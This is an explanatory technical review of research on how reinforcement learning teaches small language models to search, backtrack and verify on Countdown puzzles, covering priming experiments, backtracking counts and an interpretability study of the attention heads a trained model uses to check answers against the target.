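The annotators saw revisions become much more common, but the first judge's labels showed them falling by half. That judge had labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. Its overall agreement with the annotators was still respectable, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second judge got the trend right but scored only slightly higher, at 0.71. A researcher looking only at overall agreement would therefore not have known that the first judge had the trend backwards.

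Sixty sentences is a small sample, and the human figure after training could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. The test shows that a judge can make different errors on base and trained models, though not that judges usually fail. The difference matters because claims about new behaviour require comparing the two models.

### From MATH to Countdown

All of these phrase counts come from mathematics problems, most of them from MATH. Liu and colleagues relied on their counts when they wrote that retries already existed before their Countdown run. But Countdown is a different task, and the run started from Qwen2.5-3B, which wasn't among the base models in their keyword table. It is reasonable to guess that a closely related model would behave similarly, but these counts don't confirm it.

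The two tasks could easily differ. On a competition problem, a model may write "let's check again" after a page of algebra, but on Countdown it can discard a failed sum without comment and write the next one. Gandhi and colleagues later examined base models on Countdown.

The evidence on "wait" has the same limitation. Mini-R1's "Hey, wait" and the "But wait" in Lian's failed aha moment both came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on Countdown. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning didn't introduce the word into instruct models that lacked it, but they, too, tested models on mathematics problems rather than Countdown. Neither Schmid nor Lian published how often the untrained model wrote "wait" on Countdown, so we can't tell from these two examples whether training strengthened the habit, left it unchanged or nearly removed it.

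## What must the starting model already be able to do?

A model can't learn Countdown from rewards unless it already solves a puzzle occasionally, and it improves much more if it already tends to try again after a wrong result. The best evidence comes from Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford, who trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size in the same way. The Qwen model ended up solving twice as many puzzles, but the gap closed when they taught the Llama model some new habits before training.

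### Same rewards, different models

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using TinyZero's code and rewards on an equal mix of three- and four-number puzzles. Training ran for 250 steps. Each step used 256 puzzles, with four sampled responses per puzzle of up to 1,024 tokens each.

Qwen and Llama started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen's responses became much longer around step 30, just as its accuracy began to climb.

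The puzzles, rewards and algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the starting models. Both models solved about the same number of puzzles before training, so their initial accuracy can't explain it. Gandhi and colleagues therefore looked at how the two models approached the puzzles.

### Four behaviours, counted before training

They counted four behaviours that make reasoning more like a search and less like a straight line. The examples below are invented, for the numbers 14, 70 and 80 and the target 85:

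| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result, here against the target | "80 − 70 ÷ 14 = 75, which is not 85" |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach that has failed and replacing it | "Subtracting won't work, so I'll add instead" |
| Subgoal setting | Proposing an intermediate step to aim for | "First I'll make 5 from 70 and 14" |
| Backward chaining | Working from the target back to the given numbers | "85 is 5 more than 80, so I need a 5" |

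Verification and self-verification are the same thing, and backtracking means retrying. The other two are forms of planning and can be hard to tell apart on Countdown.

GPT-4o-mini counted the distinct instances of each of the four behaviours in every response, using a separate pass for each behaviour. Its instructions for verification included a Countdown example, "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22", so a bare comparison with the target counted even without a word such as "recheck" or "wait". This makes the method better suited to Countdown than searching for a list of reflective phrases.

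Before any training, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviours at substantially higher rates than Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The larger Llama generally showed them more often than the smaller one, but it rarely backtracked. Gandhi and colleagues plot the rates in a bar chart but give only the ranking in their text.

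Qwen already checked its answers and backtracked before training. In the Stanford run, training made it do both more often as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of either throughout. TinyZero's 3-billion-parameter run used the same Qwen base model, so it's very unlikely that training created that model's retries and checks. The TinyZero README's claim that the model "develops" these abilities is too strong.

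The ranking has weaknesses. The counts are per response, so a model that writes more can score higher without being more inclined to check its work. Park and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5 models often write guess after guess until they run out of tokens, which can raise their counts. Automated judges can also make different errors on different models. And counting retries doesn't measure whether the second attempt was better than the first.

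### Teaching Llama to backtrack

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these four behaviours. To test whether the behaviours themselves mattered, Gandhi and colleagues added them to Llama by priming, which is brief supervised training on examples before reinforcement learning.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles using only certain behaviours. For the backtracking set, for instance, they told Claude not to verify answers, set subgoals or work backwards. They trained the models on 1,000 of the resulting solutions for five passes and kept the other 200 for evaluation. They then applied reinforcement learning as before.

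The five priming sets covered backtracking alone, backtracking paired with each of the other three behaviours, and all four behaviours together. Both Llama and Qwen improved substantially after priming with such sets, and primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance.

During reinforcement learning, models primed with examples of all four behaviours came to use backtracking and verification more often and the two planning behaviours less. But when a planning behaviour was paired only with backtracking, the model kept using it, so planning was probably not harmful in itself. Verification may have replaced planning when both were available, since checking a three-number sum against the target takes little work.

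All five sets included backtracking. Nobody primed Llama with verification alone or planning alone, so we can't tell from these results whether backtracking is essential or whether one of the others would have worked just as well.

### Was it the behaviour or something else in the examples?

Priming trains the model on the answer format, longer responses and a stronger model's solutions all at once. Any of these might have helped Llama, and Gandhi and colleagues tested some of them separately.

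One control set of examples had no reasoning in it. Another had placeholder tokens in place of the reasoning, matched in length to the reasoning in the set with all four behaviours. After reinforcement learning, Llama solved about 30% to 35% of the puzzles with either set, roughly the same as without priming. Familiarity with the format and room for more tokens therefore don't explain the improvement.

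Filler is a weak control, though, because it contains no arithmetic. Claude's solutions also gave Llama practice at writing out sums for Countdown, which might have helped on its own. A stricter control would use worked solutions without backtracking.

After training on a thousand empty examples, which gave answers without reasoning, Qwen stopped exploring the four behaviours. The examples suppressed habits it had acquired in pretraining, and 250 steps of reinforcement learning did not bring them back. If the reward for correct equations could create retrying by itself, it should have been able to do so here.

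Gandhi and colleagues then primed Llama only with solutions in which Claude had reached a wrong answer. Llama did as well after this as after priming with correct solutions, so its improvement can't have come from Claude showing it how to get the right answers.

A solution that ends with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps. It might work out five combinations correctly and reject each one for good reason before giving the wrong answer. Llama could learn from such a solution to continue after a failed attempt, and reinforcement learning then favoured the responses in which continuing led to a correct equation. The experiment doesn't show that the quality of the individual steps is unimportant, because Gandhi and colleagues selected the solutions by their final answers.

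### One backtrack was better than none or three

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to supplying the missing control. The experiments used instruct models and harder puzzles of four to six numbers. The examples came from a program instead of a language model. The program searched each puzzle and wrote its solution as text, with a chosen number of wrong turns.

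One of their examples, with a target of 124, computes 47 − 27 = 20 and 20 × 10 = 200, then subtracts 47 to get 153. The text continues, "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution", then goes back to the second step and subtracts 76 instead, which gives 124. An example with no backtracks would contain only the three steps that lead to 124.

After priming and reinforcement learning, the models solved these percentages of the Countdown test puzzles:

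| Starting model | No backtracks | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 35.2 | 47.6 | 32.1 | 29.3 |

All four models performed far worse with examples that had no backtracks than with examples that had one, even though the former contained real arithmetic and correct answers. This makes it unlikely that primed Llama improved in the Stanford experiment just because it had practised Countdown sums.

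Priming Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with perfect solutions, which contain no backtracking, worked worse than not priming it. Reinforcement learning alone took the model to 47.9%, nine points higher than it reached with this priming. Perfect solutions go straight to the answer, and a model that imitates them may stop trying alternatives, much as Qwen did after the empty examples. Qwen and Llama also finished within about a point of each other when primed this way, so Qwen lost its usual advantage.

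Response lengths fit this explanation. Cai and colleagues report an average of 109 tokens for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with examples that contain no backtracks, and 796 with examples that contain one. Their printed example of a single backtrack is only a few lines long, so 796 is probably the average length of the model's own responses after training. If so, reinforcement learning had extended the single backtrack in each example into a much longer search.

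The reason three backtracks did so badly is less clear. Supervised training makes a model imitate the wrong turns as well as the recoveries, so examples with more wrong turns also train it to make more of them. A model could even learn to fail a fixed number of times before it gives the answer, whatever the puzzle. Cai and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

They argue that the best number of backtracks rises with task difficulty, since it was zero for an easier pattern-completion puzzle and five or more for Sudoku. Three tasks that differ in so many ways are weak evidence for a general rule, and individual results can be erratic. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 14.4% with no backtracks, 0% with one, 28.9% with five and 0% with ten. The Countdown result is more trustworthy because all four models did best with one backtrack.

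### Backtracking with the wrong puzzle attached

Cai and colleagues also shuffled their most successful examples, so that each puzzle came with the reasoning and answer for a different one. The examples kept the format, the word "wait" and the backtracks, but the reasoning no longer matched the numbers in the question. Reinforcement learning then achieved very little. On Countdown, the reward rose slightly over the first 60 to 80 updates and then levelled off.

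A response from the shuffled run looks carefully reasoned but ends in a wrong answer. The model computes 951 − 48 as 885 (it is 903) and writes that this "doesn't lead to the correct solution". It returns to an earlier step, reaches 933 and writes that this matches the problem. But its final answer equals −1,377 and uses 36 twice.

The wrong solutions in Gandhi and colleagues' examples were still paired with the right puzzles, which probably explains why those examples worked and the shuffled ones didn't. A model can be rewarded for abandoning one sum and trying another only if the sums use the numbers it was given. A model that has learned the wording of a retry, but not how to apply it to those numbers, gains almost nothing from further training.

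Cai and colleagues also ran a milder test, using responses from a model they had already trained on Countdown. They primed one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with that model's correct responses and another with its incorrect ones. After reinforcement learning, the copy primed with correct responses solved 37.5% of the puzzles and the other solved 40.5%, so correctness again made little difference as long as the reasoning was about the puzzle.

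### Changing what the model had read

All the priming examples so far were Countdown puzzles, so Llama might have learned a trick that works only in this game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried to teach it the same habits with more general text.

They first had Qwen2.5-32B examine 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even in these documents, as one would expect, since writers usually publish only the argument that worked.

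They then sorted OpenWebMath documents into one set that showed the four behaviours and another that showed very little of them. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each. They continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on one set or the other before training it on Countdown.

Llama became comparable to Qwen with the behaviour-rich set, but with the other set it improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama. The same model had rewritten both sets, and they contained the same amount of mathematical text in the same layout, so neither extra mathematics nor imitation of Qwen's writing style can explain the difference. The habits also carried over from general mathematics to Countdown, which the texts did not cover.

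However, the instructions to Qwen2.5-32B explicitly asked for thoughts that contained the target behaviours when rewriting the first set, but not the second. Qwen may therefore have added some of the backtracking in the first set, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering ordinary web pages would be enough.

*OctoThinker Revisiting Mid Training In the Era of RL Scaling* reports that a Llama-3.2 model with altered mid-training greatly outperformed the original under reinforcement learning and matched Qwen. Llama's weaker results therefore depend heavily on what the model learned before reinforcement learning and are not fixed by its design.

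### Are the behaviours really a precondition?

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the four behaviours help cause improvement, and their experiments support this. Llama did better when they added the behaviours, while Qwen stopped showing them and did worse after training on empty examples. They also make the stronger claim that the behaviours are a precondition for effective learning.

Llama is a partial exception. Its accuracy rose from a low level to about 30%, even though it showed very little backtracking or verification. Some of that improvement must have come from something else, such as learning the format or making better first guesses.

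*SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% during reinforcement learning in Mistral-Small-24B, a 24-billion-parameter model from another family. DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also started with low rates of verification and of enumeration, in which a model works through the possible cases, and both rates rose about three- or fourfold. These results show that a model can start with very little of a behaviour and end up with a lot of it, although they don't come from Countdown, and the Mistral model is eight times the size of the Stanford models.

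In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 0.4% of Countdown puzzles before training and 47.9% after training with rewards alone. The 0.4% probably understates what the model could do, because the checker rejected any answer with an equals sign, and a model can easily write one before it has learned the format. Even so, very few of its early responses can have earned the reward for a correct answer.

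The model trained on rewards alone did retry. For the numbers 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8 and the target 194, one response makes seven attempts, and the closest reaches 193. Two attempts repeat earlier ones, one of them with the terms in a different order. Cai and colleagues call such corrections "lazy" because the model restarts the whole calculation without locating the error. They suspect it picked up the habit in pretraining.

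Training can build on a habit that appears in only one response out of a thousand, if those responses sometimes earn a reward, but not on one that never appears.

### How often a success turns up

Suppose that a model solves a puzzle with probability *p* each time it tries. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, it fails eight times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^8. The chance that a group of eight responses contains at least one correct answer is therefore

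1 − (1 − *p*)^8

The same formula works for other group sizes with a different exponent:

| Success rate per response | Groups of 4 with a correct answer | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.4% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% |

At a success rate of 1%, more than nine in ten groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. Under GRPO, the model can learn at most the format from those groups. PPO doesn't compare responses within a group, but it also can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never samples.

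A low starting success rate makes learning slow at first but doesn't prevent it. The Stanford run used 256 puzzles per step with four responses to each, so a model with a success rate of 0.4% would still produce about four correct responses per step. If the updates raise the success rate from 1% to 10%, the share of eight-response groups with at least one correct answer rises from 7.7% to 57%. More successes then bring more useful updates, which may be one reason accuracy can stay flat for a while and then climb quickly.

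The average success rate can be misleading if the successes are concentrated on a few easy puzzles. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving each puzzle in the easiest tenth and no chance on the rest. Its average would be 1%, but only 5.7% of its groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer, all on the easy puzzles. Training would then reinforce whatever works on those puzzles, which might be a quick guess.

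The same arithmetic suggests why priming is so powerful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model retries in 2% of its responses and gets a fifth of those right. Then only 0.4% of its responses both retry and are correct, and about 3% of groups of eight responses contain one. If priming makes the model retry every time, with the same success rate, 83% of groups contain one. A model can therefore benefit from priming even if its attempts get no better.

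### Why did the 0.5-billion-parameter model fail?

TinyZero's smallest model guessed a solution and stopped, while its models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to search, check and revise. The smallest model may have been too small to carry out a search, or it may have succeeded too rarely to learn from the rewards. The result therefore doesn't establish that a model needs about a billion parameters to search.

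A lack of capacity to search is probably not the main obstacle. The model in *Stream of Search* had only 250 million parameters, half as many as a 0.5B model, and solved 51% of new four-number puzzles after training on recorded searches. It was trained only on Countdown, so it didn't have to use any parameters for general language, but it shows that a network of that size can keep track of a search and do the arithmetic.

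In student coursework at Stanford, which is weaker evidence, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 56% of the Countdown puzzles it was given in a single try after standard reinforcement learning. Further training stages, including fine-tuning on its own correct responses, raised this to 62%. So the model that only guessed in TinyZero's run can learn the game quite well with different training.

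We would also expect the format reward to teach a model to guess once and stop, and it left some of Park and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models stuck in the same way. Some of them escaped when the trainer sampled more responses per puzzle or used different puzzles. With these changes, training more often had a useful response to reinforce, though the models' capacity stayed the same.

Model size still affects the reward signal through arithmetic accuracy. An attempt with four numbers takes three operations. A model that gets each operation right 90% of the time gets all three right about 73% of the time, but at 70% per operation this falls to about 34%. The checker doesn't penalize arithmetic errors in the reasoning, but a model that miscalculates will discard correct combinations and accept wrong ones, so its retries will earn less reward.

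Smaller models may also learn different habits. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters mainly learned to set subgoals, which they did about four to five times as often as before training. Some demonstrations may also be too elaborate for smaller models. When the Stanford students trained their model on 1,200 synthetic searches written with ten new special tokens, and rewarded it for using that structure, it solved only 32% of the puzzles and gave no answer in 54% of its responses.

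A simpler kind of backtracking did help a model of this size on another task. Cai and colleagues primed Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with solutions to MATH problems, either unchanged or rewritten to include one mistake and its correction. After further training, the model primed with the rewritten solutions solved 25.7% of the problems, compared with 20.8% for the one primed with the originals. A much larger model rewrote the solutions, so its style may account for some of the gain.

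The supposed threshold at 1.5 billion parameters looks even weaker given the results for larger models. Llama-3.1-70B backtracked less than Qwen2.5-3B before training, and after priming with one backtrack, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finished ten points below the 3-billion-parameter version. On Countdown, a model's size poorly predicts how much it will gain from reinforcement learning unless one also knows what it does after its first attempt fails.

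## How does a trained model check an attempt internally?

A Countdown model can check an attempt by detecting whether the number it has just written matches the target in the prompt. In one model trained with TinyZero's code, switching off as few as 3 of the 576 attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier text, could stop the model from recognising its own correct answers. The base model already had a similar mechanism. Training may have made the model depend on fewer heads, though the evidence for this is weaker.

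In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, rewarding both format and correctness. TinyZero's 3-billion-parameter run had started from the same base model.

### A verdict in the same place every time

By the end of training, the model listed its attempts in a fixed layout, much as Mini-R1 did late in its run. It wrote a combination, worked out the value and added "(this works)" if the value matched the target. If it didn't match, the model added "not" and the target in brackets, such as "(not 28)".

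Lee and colleagues attribute this uniformity to mode collapse, a loss of variety that reinforcement learning often causes. Mode collapse is usually a drawback, but here it made the model much easier to study. Because the layout is fixed, a program can find the same point in thousands of attempts and read the model's conclusion from the next word, "this" or "not". In ordinary prose, a check can appear anywhere and in any wording, so a researcher would first have to decide where it happens.

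The paper's sample response is for the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28:

| Attempt | Value the model wrote | True value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | 6 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 ÷ 20 | 28 | 28 | this works |

In the first attempt, the model gave 40 − 14 as 10, although it correctly gave 26 on the next line. All five verdicts are right for the numbers the model wrote, even where the number itself was wrong. The model can therefore compare a result with the target correctly even when its arithmetic is wrong. The mistake did no harm here, because 6 is not 28 either.

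It did more harm in another response, where the numbers were 3, 87 and 38 and the target was 46. The model's first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, was a correct solution. But the model calculated 87 − 38 as 116, reached 113 and wrote "(not 46)". It again compared its result with the target correctly, and so discarded the right answer. A later line in the same response, 38 + 38 − 3, uses 38 twice and leaves out 87, but the model noted only that the result is not 46.

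When this model checks an attempt, it therefore does not redo the sum or confirm that the attempt uses the right numbers, although the reward depended on both.

### The parts of the network

Qwen2.5-3B processes text through 36 layers in sequence. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

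Every layer contains two kinds of component, one of which is the attention head. Each head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 100%, and adds a mixture of their information, weighted by those shares, to the current hidden state. Qwen2.5-3B has 16 heads in each layer.

Gated linear units, or GLUs, work on one token at a time. A GLU has thousands of vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that it can add to the hidden state in varying amounts:

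GLU output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + *m*₃*v*₃ + …

The vectors *v* stay fixed after training. The activations *m* depend on the current hidden state and determine how much each vector contributes. Some vectors make particular words more likely when their activations are high.

Lee and colleagues used two main tools, linear probes and ablation, to find out what these parts do. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state to predict, for example, whether the model has found a solution. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains this information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Ablation tests whether the model relies on a component. The researcher switches the component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and looks for changes in what the model writes.

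### Reading the verdict before the model writes it

Lee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, on 327,680 examples, to predict whether the model would write "this" or "not". The input was the layer's hidden state just after the model had written the result and just before it wrote the opening bracket. On 512 further examples, accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. The hidden state therefore contains information about the verdict before the model starts writing it.

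The paper doesn't give the proportion of failed attempts in the full data set, so the probe's 90% accuracy is hard to judge. In the sample response, four of the five attempts fail, so a probe that always predicted "not" would be right 80% of the time.

A second technique, the logit lens, shows how the verdict develops from layer to layer. It converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When these probabilities were averaged over 300 samples in which the model had reached a correct solution, the most likely token at layer 27 was "SUCCESS", with a probability of 0.68. By layer 31 it was "yes". The word "this" became the most likely token only at layer 33, and its probability rose to 0.98 at layer 36. After incorrect attempts, the most likely token in layers 26 to 30 was a Chinese expression for "does not conform".

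The model thus seems to represent success or failure in a general way before it settles on the word that its fixed layout requires.

Each probe also supplies two directions in the space of hidden states, one for "solution found" and one for "no solution". Lee and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + 20 × probe direction

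The researchers steered the model at layers 24 to 36. On the puzzle with 3, 87 and 38, the steered model correctly computed 87 − 38 + 3 as 52, then wrote "Yes, we got it!" and submitted it, although the target was 46. In a second example, it accepted 66 when the target was 68, then changed a 34 to a 32 when copying out the answer.

The third example was less successful. After a wrong result, the model wrote an exclamation mark and "Indeed", but then went back to trying combinations. Lee and colleagues describe steering as a side experiment and give no success rate, so the examples show that the probe directions can change a verdict but not how reliably. All three examples steer the model towards accepting a result, although the paper reports that steering can also make it reject one.

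### Vectors for "correctly" and "failed"

Lee and colleagues then used the probe directions to find relevant GLU vectors. In each layer, they selected the 50 vectors closest in direction to "solution found" and the 50 closest to "no solution", which gave 3,600 vectors, or about 0.9% of the model's GLU vectors.

Many of these vectors, mostly in the second half of the network, favour words clearly related to checking. One in layer 30 favours "correctly", "accurately" and a Chinese word for "correct". One in layer 26 favours words for "failed" and "not enough". Reversing a vector's sign often reverses its meaning. For example, the reversed layer 30 vector favours "wrong", "incorrect" and "invalid". The success vectors tend to favour English words and the failure vectors Chinese ones, with exceptions in both groups.

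Lee and colleagues switched off the success vectors to test whether the model needs them to recognise a correct answer, since a vector's association with the word "correctly" does not prove that it does. When they applied the logit lens again, "This" was still the most likely next word after a correct attempt, but its probability had fallen.

Lee and colleagues give two figures for the fall in probability, from 0.98 to 0.70 in the text and from 0.98 to 0.54 in a caption. The full chart in their appendix shows 0.54 at layer 35 and 0.70 at layer 36, the last layer, so 0.70 is the figure for the model's output. The shorter chart in the main text appears to have these results shifted by one row. The appendix caption gives a third figure, 0.51, which doesn't match the appendix chart.

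Even the fall to 0.70 overstates the effect, because most of the lost probability went to "yes", the other word for success. "Yes" rose from 0.02 to 0.28, while "not" reached only 0.01. Together, the two words for success had a probability of about 1.00 with these vectors and 0.98 without them, so the model remained almost as likely to label the attempt a success.

### Heads that look back at the target

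Since the target is in the prompt, the model could check a result by attending back to the prompt for the same number. Lee and colleagues searched for attention heads that did this, keeping every head that put at least 10% of its attention on the target when the model had just produced the correct value. They found 33 such heads out of 576. All but one were in layer 22 or earlier, whereas most of the readable GLU vectors were in later layers.

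This order suggests a simple mechanism. Once the model has written 28, the heads find the 28 in the prompt and add a signal to the hidden state. The later GLU vectors respond to this signal and make words for success more likely. If the model has written 34, the heads find no matching target and add no signal.

Lee had tried a rougher version of the test in *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* (2025), an earlier post from the same project. The puzzle was to make 62 from 11, 5 and 68. Lee switched off 29 heads chosen by eye from a chart of where each head was attending. The model still found 68 − 11 + 5 and correctly gave its value as 62, but then wrote "(not 62 - 11 + 5)". It tried and rejected the same combination again, then moved on to others.

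The paper replaced this selection by eye with a score. For each of the 33 heads, Lee and colleagues calculated how strongly the head's output weights would activate the success vectors, averaged over a chosen number of vectors. Each vector has two sets of input weights, called gate and up, and its activation is

activation = SiLU(gate · *x*) × (up · *x*)

Here *x* is the input, the dot means a weighted sum, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. To compute the score, Lee and colleagues replaced *x* with the head's output weights. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one at a time until the model no longer confirmed any correct solution. When they averaged the score over 200 vectors, this took three heads, all in layer 17.

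### What happened when they switched parts off

For the main ablation tests, Lee and colleagues used 300 samples in which the model had originally found a correct solution and confirmed it. They had the model generate 100 tokens for each sample and switched off the chosen components whenever it was about to judge an attempt. They counted an intervention as successful if the model found a solution but failed to confirm it.

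They counted a case as a partial success when the model marked a correct attempt as wrong but still used it as the answer, as in "68 - 11 + 5 = 62 (not 62) So, the answer is 68 - 11 + 5".

Switching off all 33 heads, or only the three in layer 17, almost always stopped the model from confirming a correct solution, and it kept generating attempts. As a control, Lee and colleagues switched off the same numbers of randomly chosen heads, in five runs each. They chart the rates for all these tests and describe the results for the selected heads as "near perfect", but don't give exact percentages.

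Turning off the three heads lowered most of the success vectors' activations to around zero or below. In the logit lens, the words for success disappeared, and the final predictions closely resembled those after a wrong attempt. This supports the idea that the heads activate the vectors. But turning off only the success vectors did not change the model's verdict, so the heads must also influence it in other ways.

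Switching off both the success and failure vectors made the model miss more correct solutions than switching off the success vectors alone. This is surprising because removing the failure vectors should make the model accept more attempts. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to SiLU, which gives small negative values for negative inputs instead of zero (SiLU(−1) is about −0.27). An inactive failure vector can therefore have a slightly negative activation, which reverses its direction and adds a little support for success. Switching it off removes that support.

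These tests show that the heads are necessary for accepting a correct answer. They are weaker evidence about rejection, because the model had originally confirmed a solution in every test sample. The model seems to output "not" unless it receives a signal that the numbers match. If so, a model without these heads would still correctly reject every wrong attempt, but only because it would reject every attempt.

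### Was the mechanism there before training?

Lee and colleagues repeated the ablations on the base model, Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning. The base model does not use the fixed layout on its own, so they put five worked Countdown examples in that layout into the prompt. It could then solve puzzles in the same style, with a verdict after each attempt.

Switching off the 33 heads also almost always stopped the base model from confirming correct solutions, if partial successes count. Heads that attend to the target therefore already played a similar role before training. The three heads in layer 17 were less important in the base model, where switching them off prevented confirmation less often than in the trained model.

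Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads. Earlier research on fine-tuning had found similar effects. The result for the 33 heads is good evidence that the mechanism existed before this training, because a model that had never trained on the Countdown reward could already compare its results with the target.

The evidence for concentration is less convincing. Lee and colleagues chose the three heads using the trained model's vectors and checked them on the trained model, so we would expect them to matter most there. The prompts also differed, because only the base model's included five worked examples. The extra numbers, targets and verdicts in those examples might alone have led it to use additional heads. Giving the trained model the same five examples would show how much the prompt matters.

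In *Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models* (2025), Lee also compared the two models' weights for the GLU vectors and attention heads identified in the project's earlier posts, including the three heads in layer 17. The weights pointed in the same direction before and after training, with a cosine similarity of 1, and their overall size usually changed by less than 0.00001.

So training barely changed the parts that do the matching, which is strong evidence that it did not create them. The small size of the change also makes the claim about concentration harder to explain. If the three heads have almost the same weights as before, they may matter more because they receive different inputs or because other heads now contribute less. Tiny changes across the whole network can have a large combined effect, and something like this must have happened, since the trained model writes its lists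 of attempts without needing examples.

The base model can check an attempt when shown how, but we can't infer from this how often it would check unprompted. Gandhi and colleagues, whose counts are better evidence of that, found verification in the same base model before training.

### A larger model that corrected itself

Lee and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model on reasoning traces, so it learned from those traces rather than from a Countdown reward. The researchers again put five worked examples in the prompt.

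They adapted the small model's probe to the large model instead of training a new one. To do this, they took the vectors that each model uses to represent 100,000 randomly chosen tokens and fitted a linear transformation from the small model's vectors to the large model's. Applying the same transformation to the probe gave them usable directions in the large model. The GLU vectors closest to these directions favoured words such as "success", "equal", "cannot" and "none", much as in the Countdown model.

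The attention heads were much more spread out. With a threshold of 5% of a head's attention, which Lee and colleagues lowered from 10% because the prompt was longer, 552 of the model's 1,920 heads qualified. The scoring method reduced this to 351. The results for the three models compare as follows:

| Model | Heads switched off | Share of all heads | Failed to confirm a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
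| Trained on Countdown | 33 | 5.7% | almost always |
| Trained on Countdown | 3 | 0.5% | almost always |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 33 | 5.7% | almost always, counting partial successes |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 3 | 0.5% | less often |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 552 | 28.8% | mostly partial successes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 351 | 18.3% | mostly partial successes, at a higher rate than with 552 |

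In a typical partial success, the 14-billion-parameter model marked a correct solution as wrong, then corrected itself, writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take the recovery as a hint that this model has a larger checking mechanism, parts of which the ablation did not cover.

A simpler possibility is that the heads were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait", because the researchers switched them off only when a verdict was due. The model could then have repeated the comparison and got it right. The Countdown model could have done the same, but it follows a rigid layout that goes straight from a rejected attempt to the next one. Keeping the heads off for the rest of the response would help distinguish these explanations.

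The results also depended heavily on the threshold. At 10%, the ablation succeeded fully in only 0.4% of cases and partially in 25%. At 2.5%, it switched off so many heads that the model more often abandoned the layout. Even at 5%, the tests switched off 18% or 29% of the model's heads, which could disrupt much more than checking. The result for the larger model is therefore far less specific than the one for three heads in layer 17.

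### How complete is the explanation?

The number three depends on the method. When Lee and colleagues averaged the score over 50 or 300 vectors instead of 200, they had to switch off 15 or 12 heads to stop the model from confirming any solution. Ranking the heads by how much attention they gave to the target took 8, and two other rankings took 17 each. (For an average over 100 vectors, their table gives a count of 100 but lists only six heads.)

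All seven lists include head 14 in layer 17 and at least one of the other two heads from the smallest set. Head 14 was not enough by itself; the procedure that found the smallest set started with it and had to add the other two.

Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found a full circuit, meaning a complete account of the components involved and how they interact. They score each head separately, without accounting for the processing in the layers between the heads and the GLU vectors. They studied only one trained model, and no published work appears to have repeated the ablations on another model trained on Countdown.

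The most important limitation is that the target is in the prompt. Lee and colleagues chose Countdown partly because this let them predict that attention heads would be involved, and Lee acknowledges in a post on attention that the result was "perhaps expected" in hindsight. Most problems do not supply the answer in advance. In DeepSeek's famous transcript, for example, the model had to find the sum of an equation's solutions, and the prompt contained no number to match.

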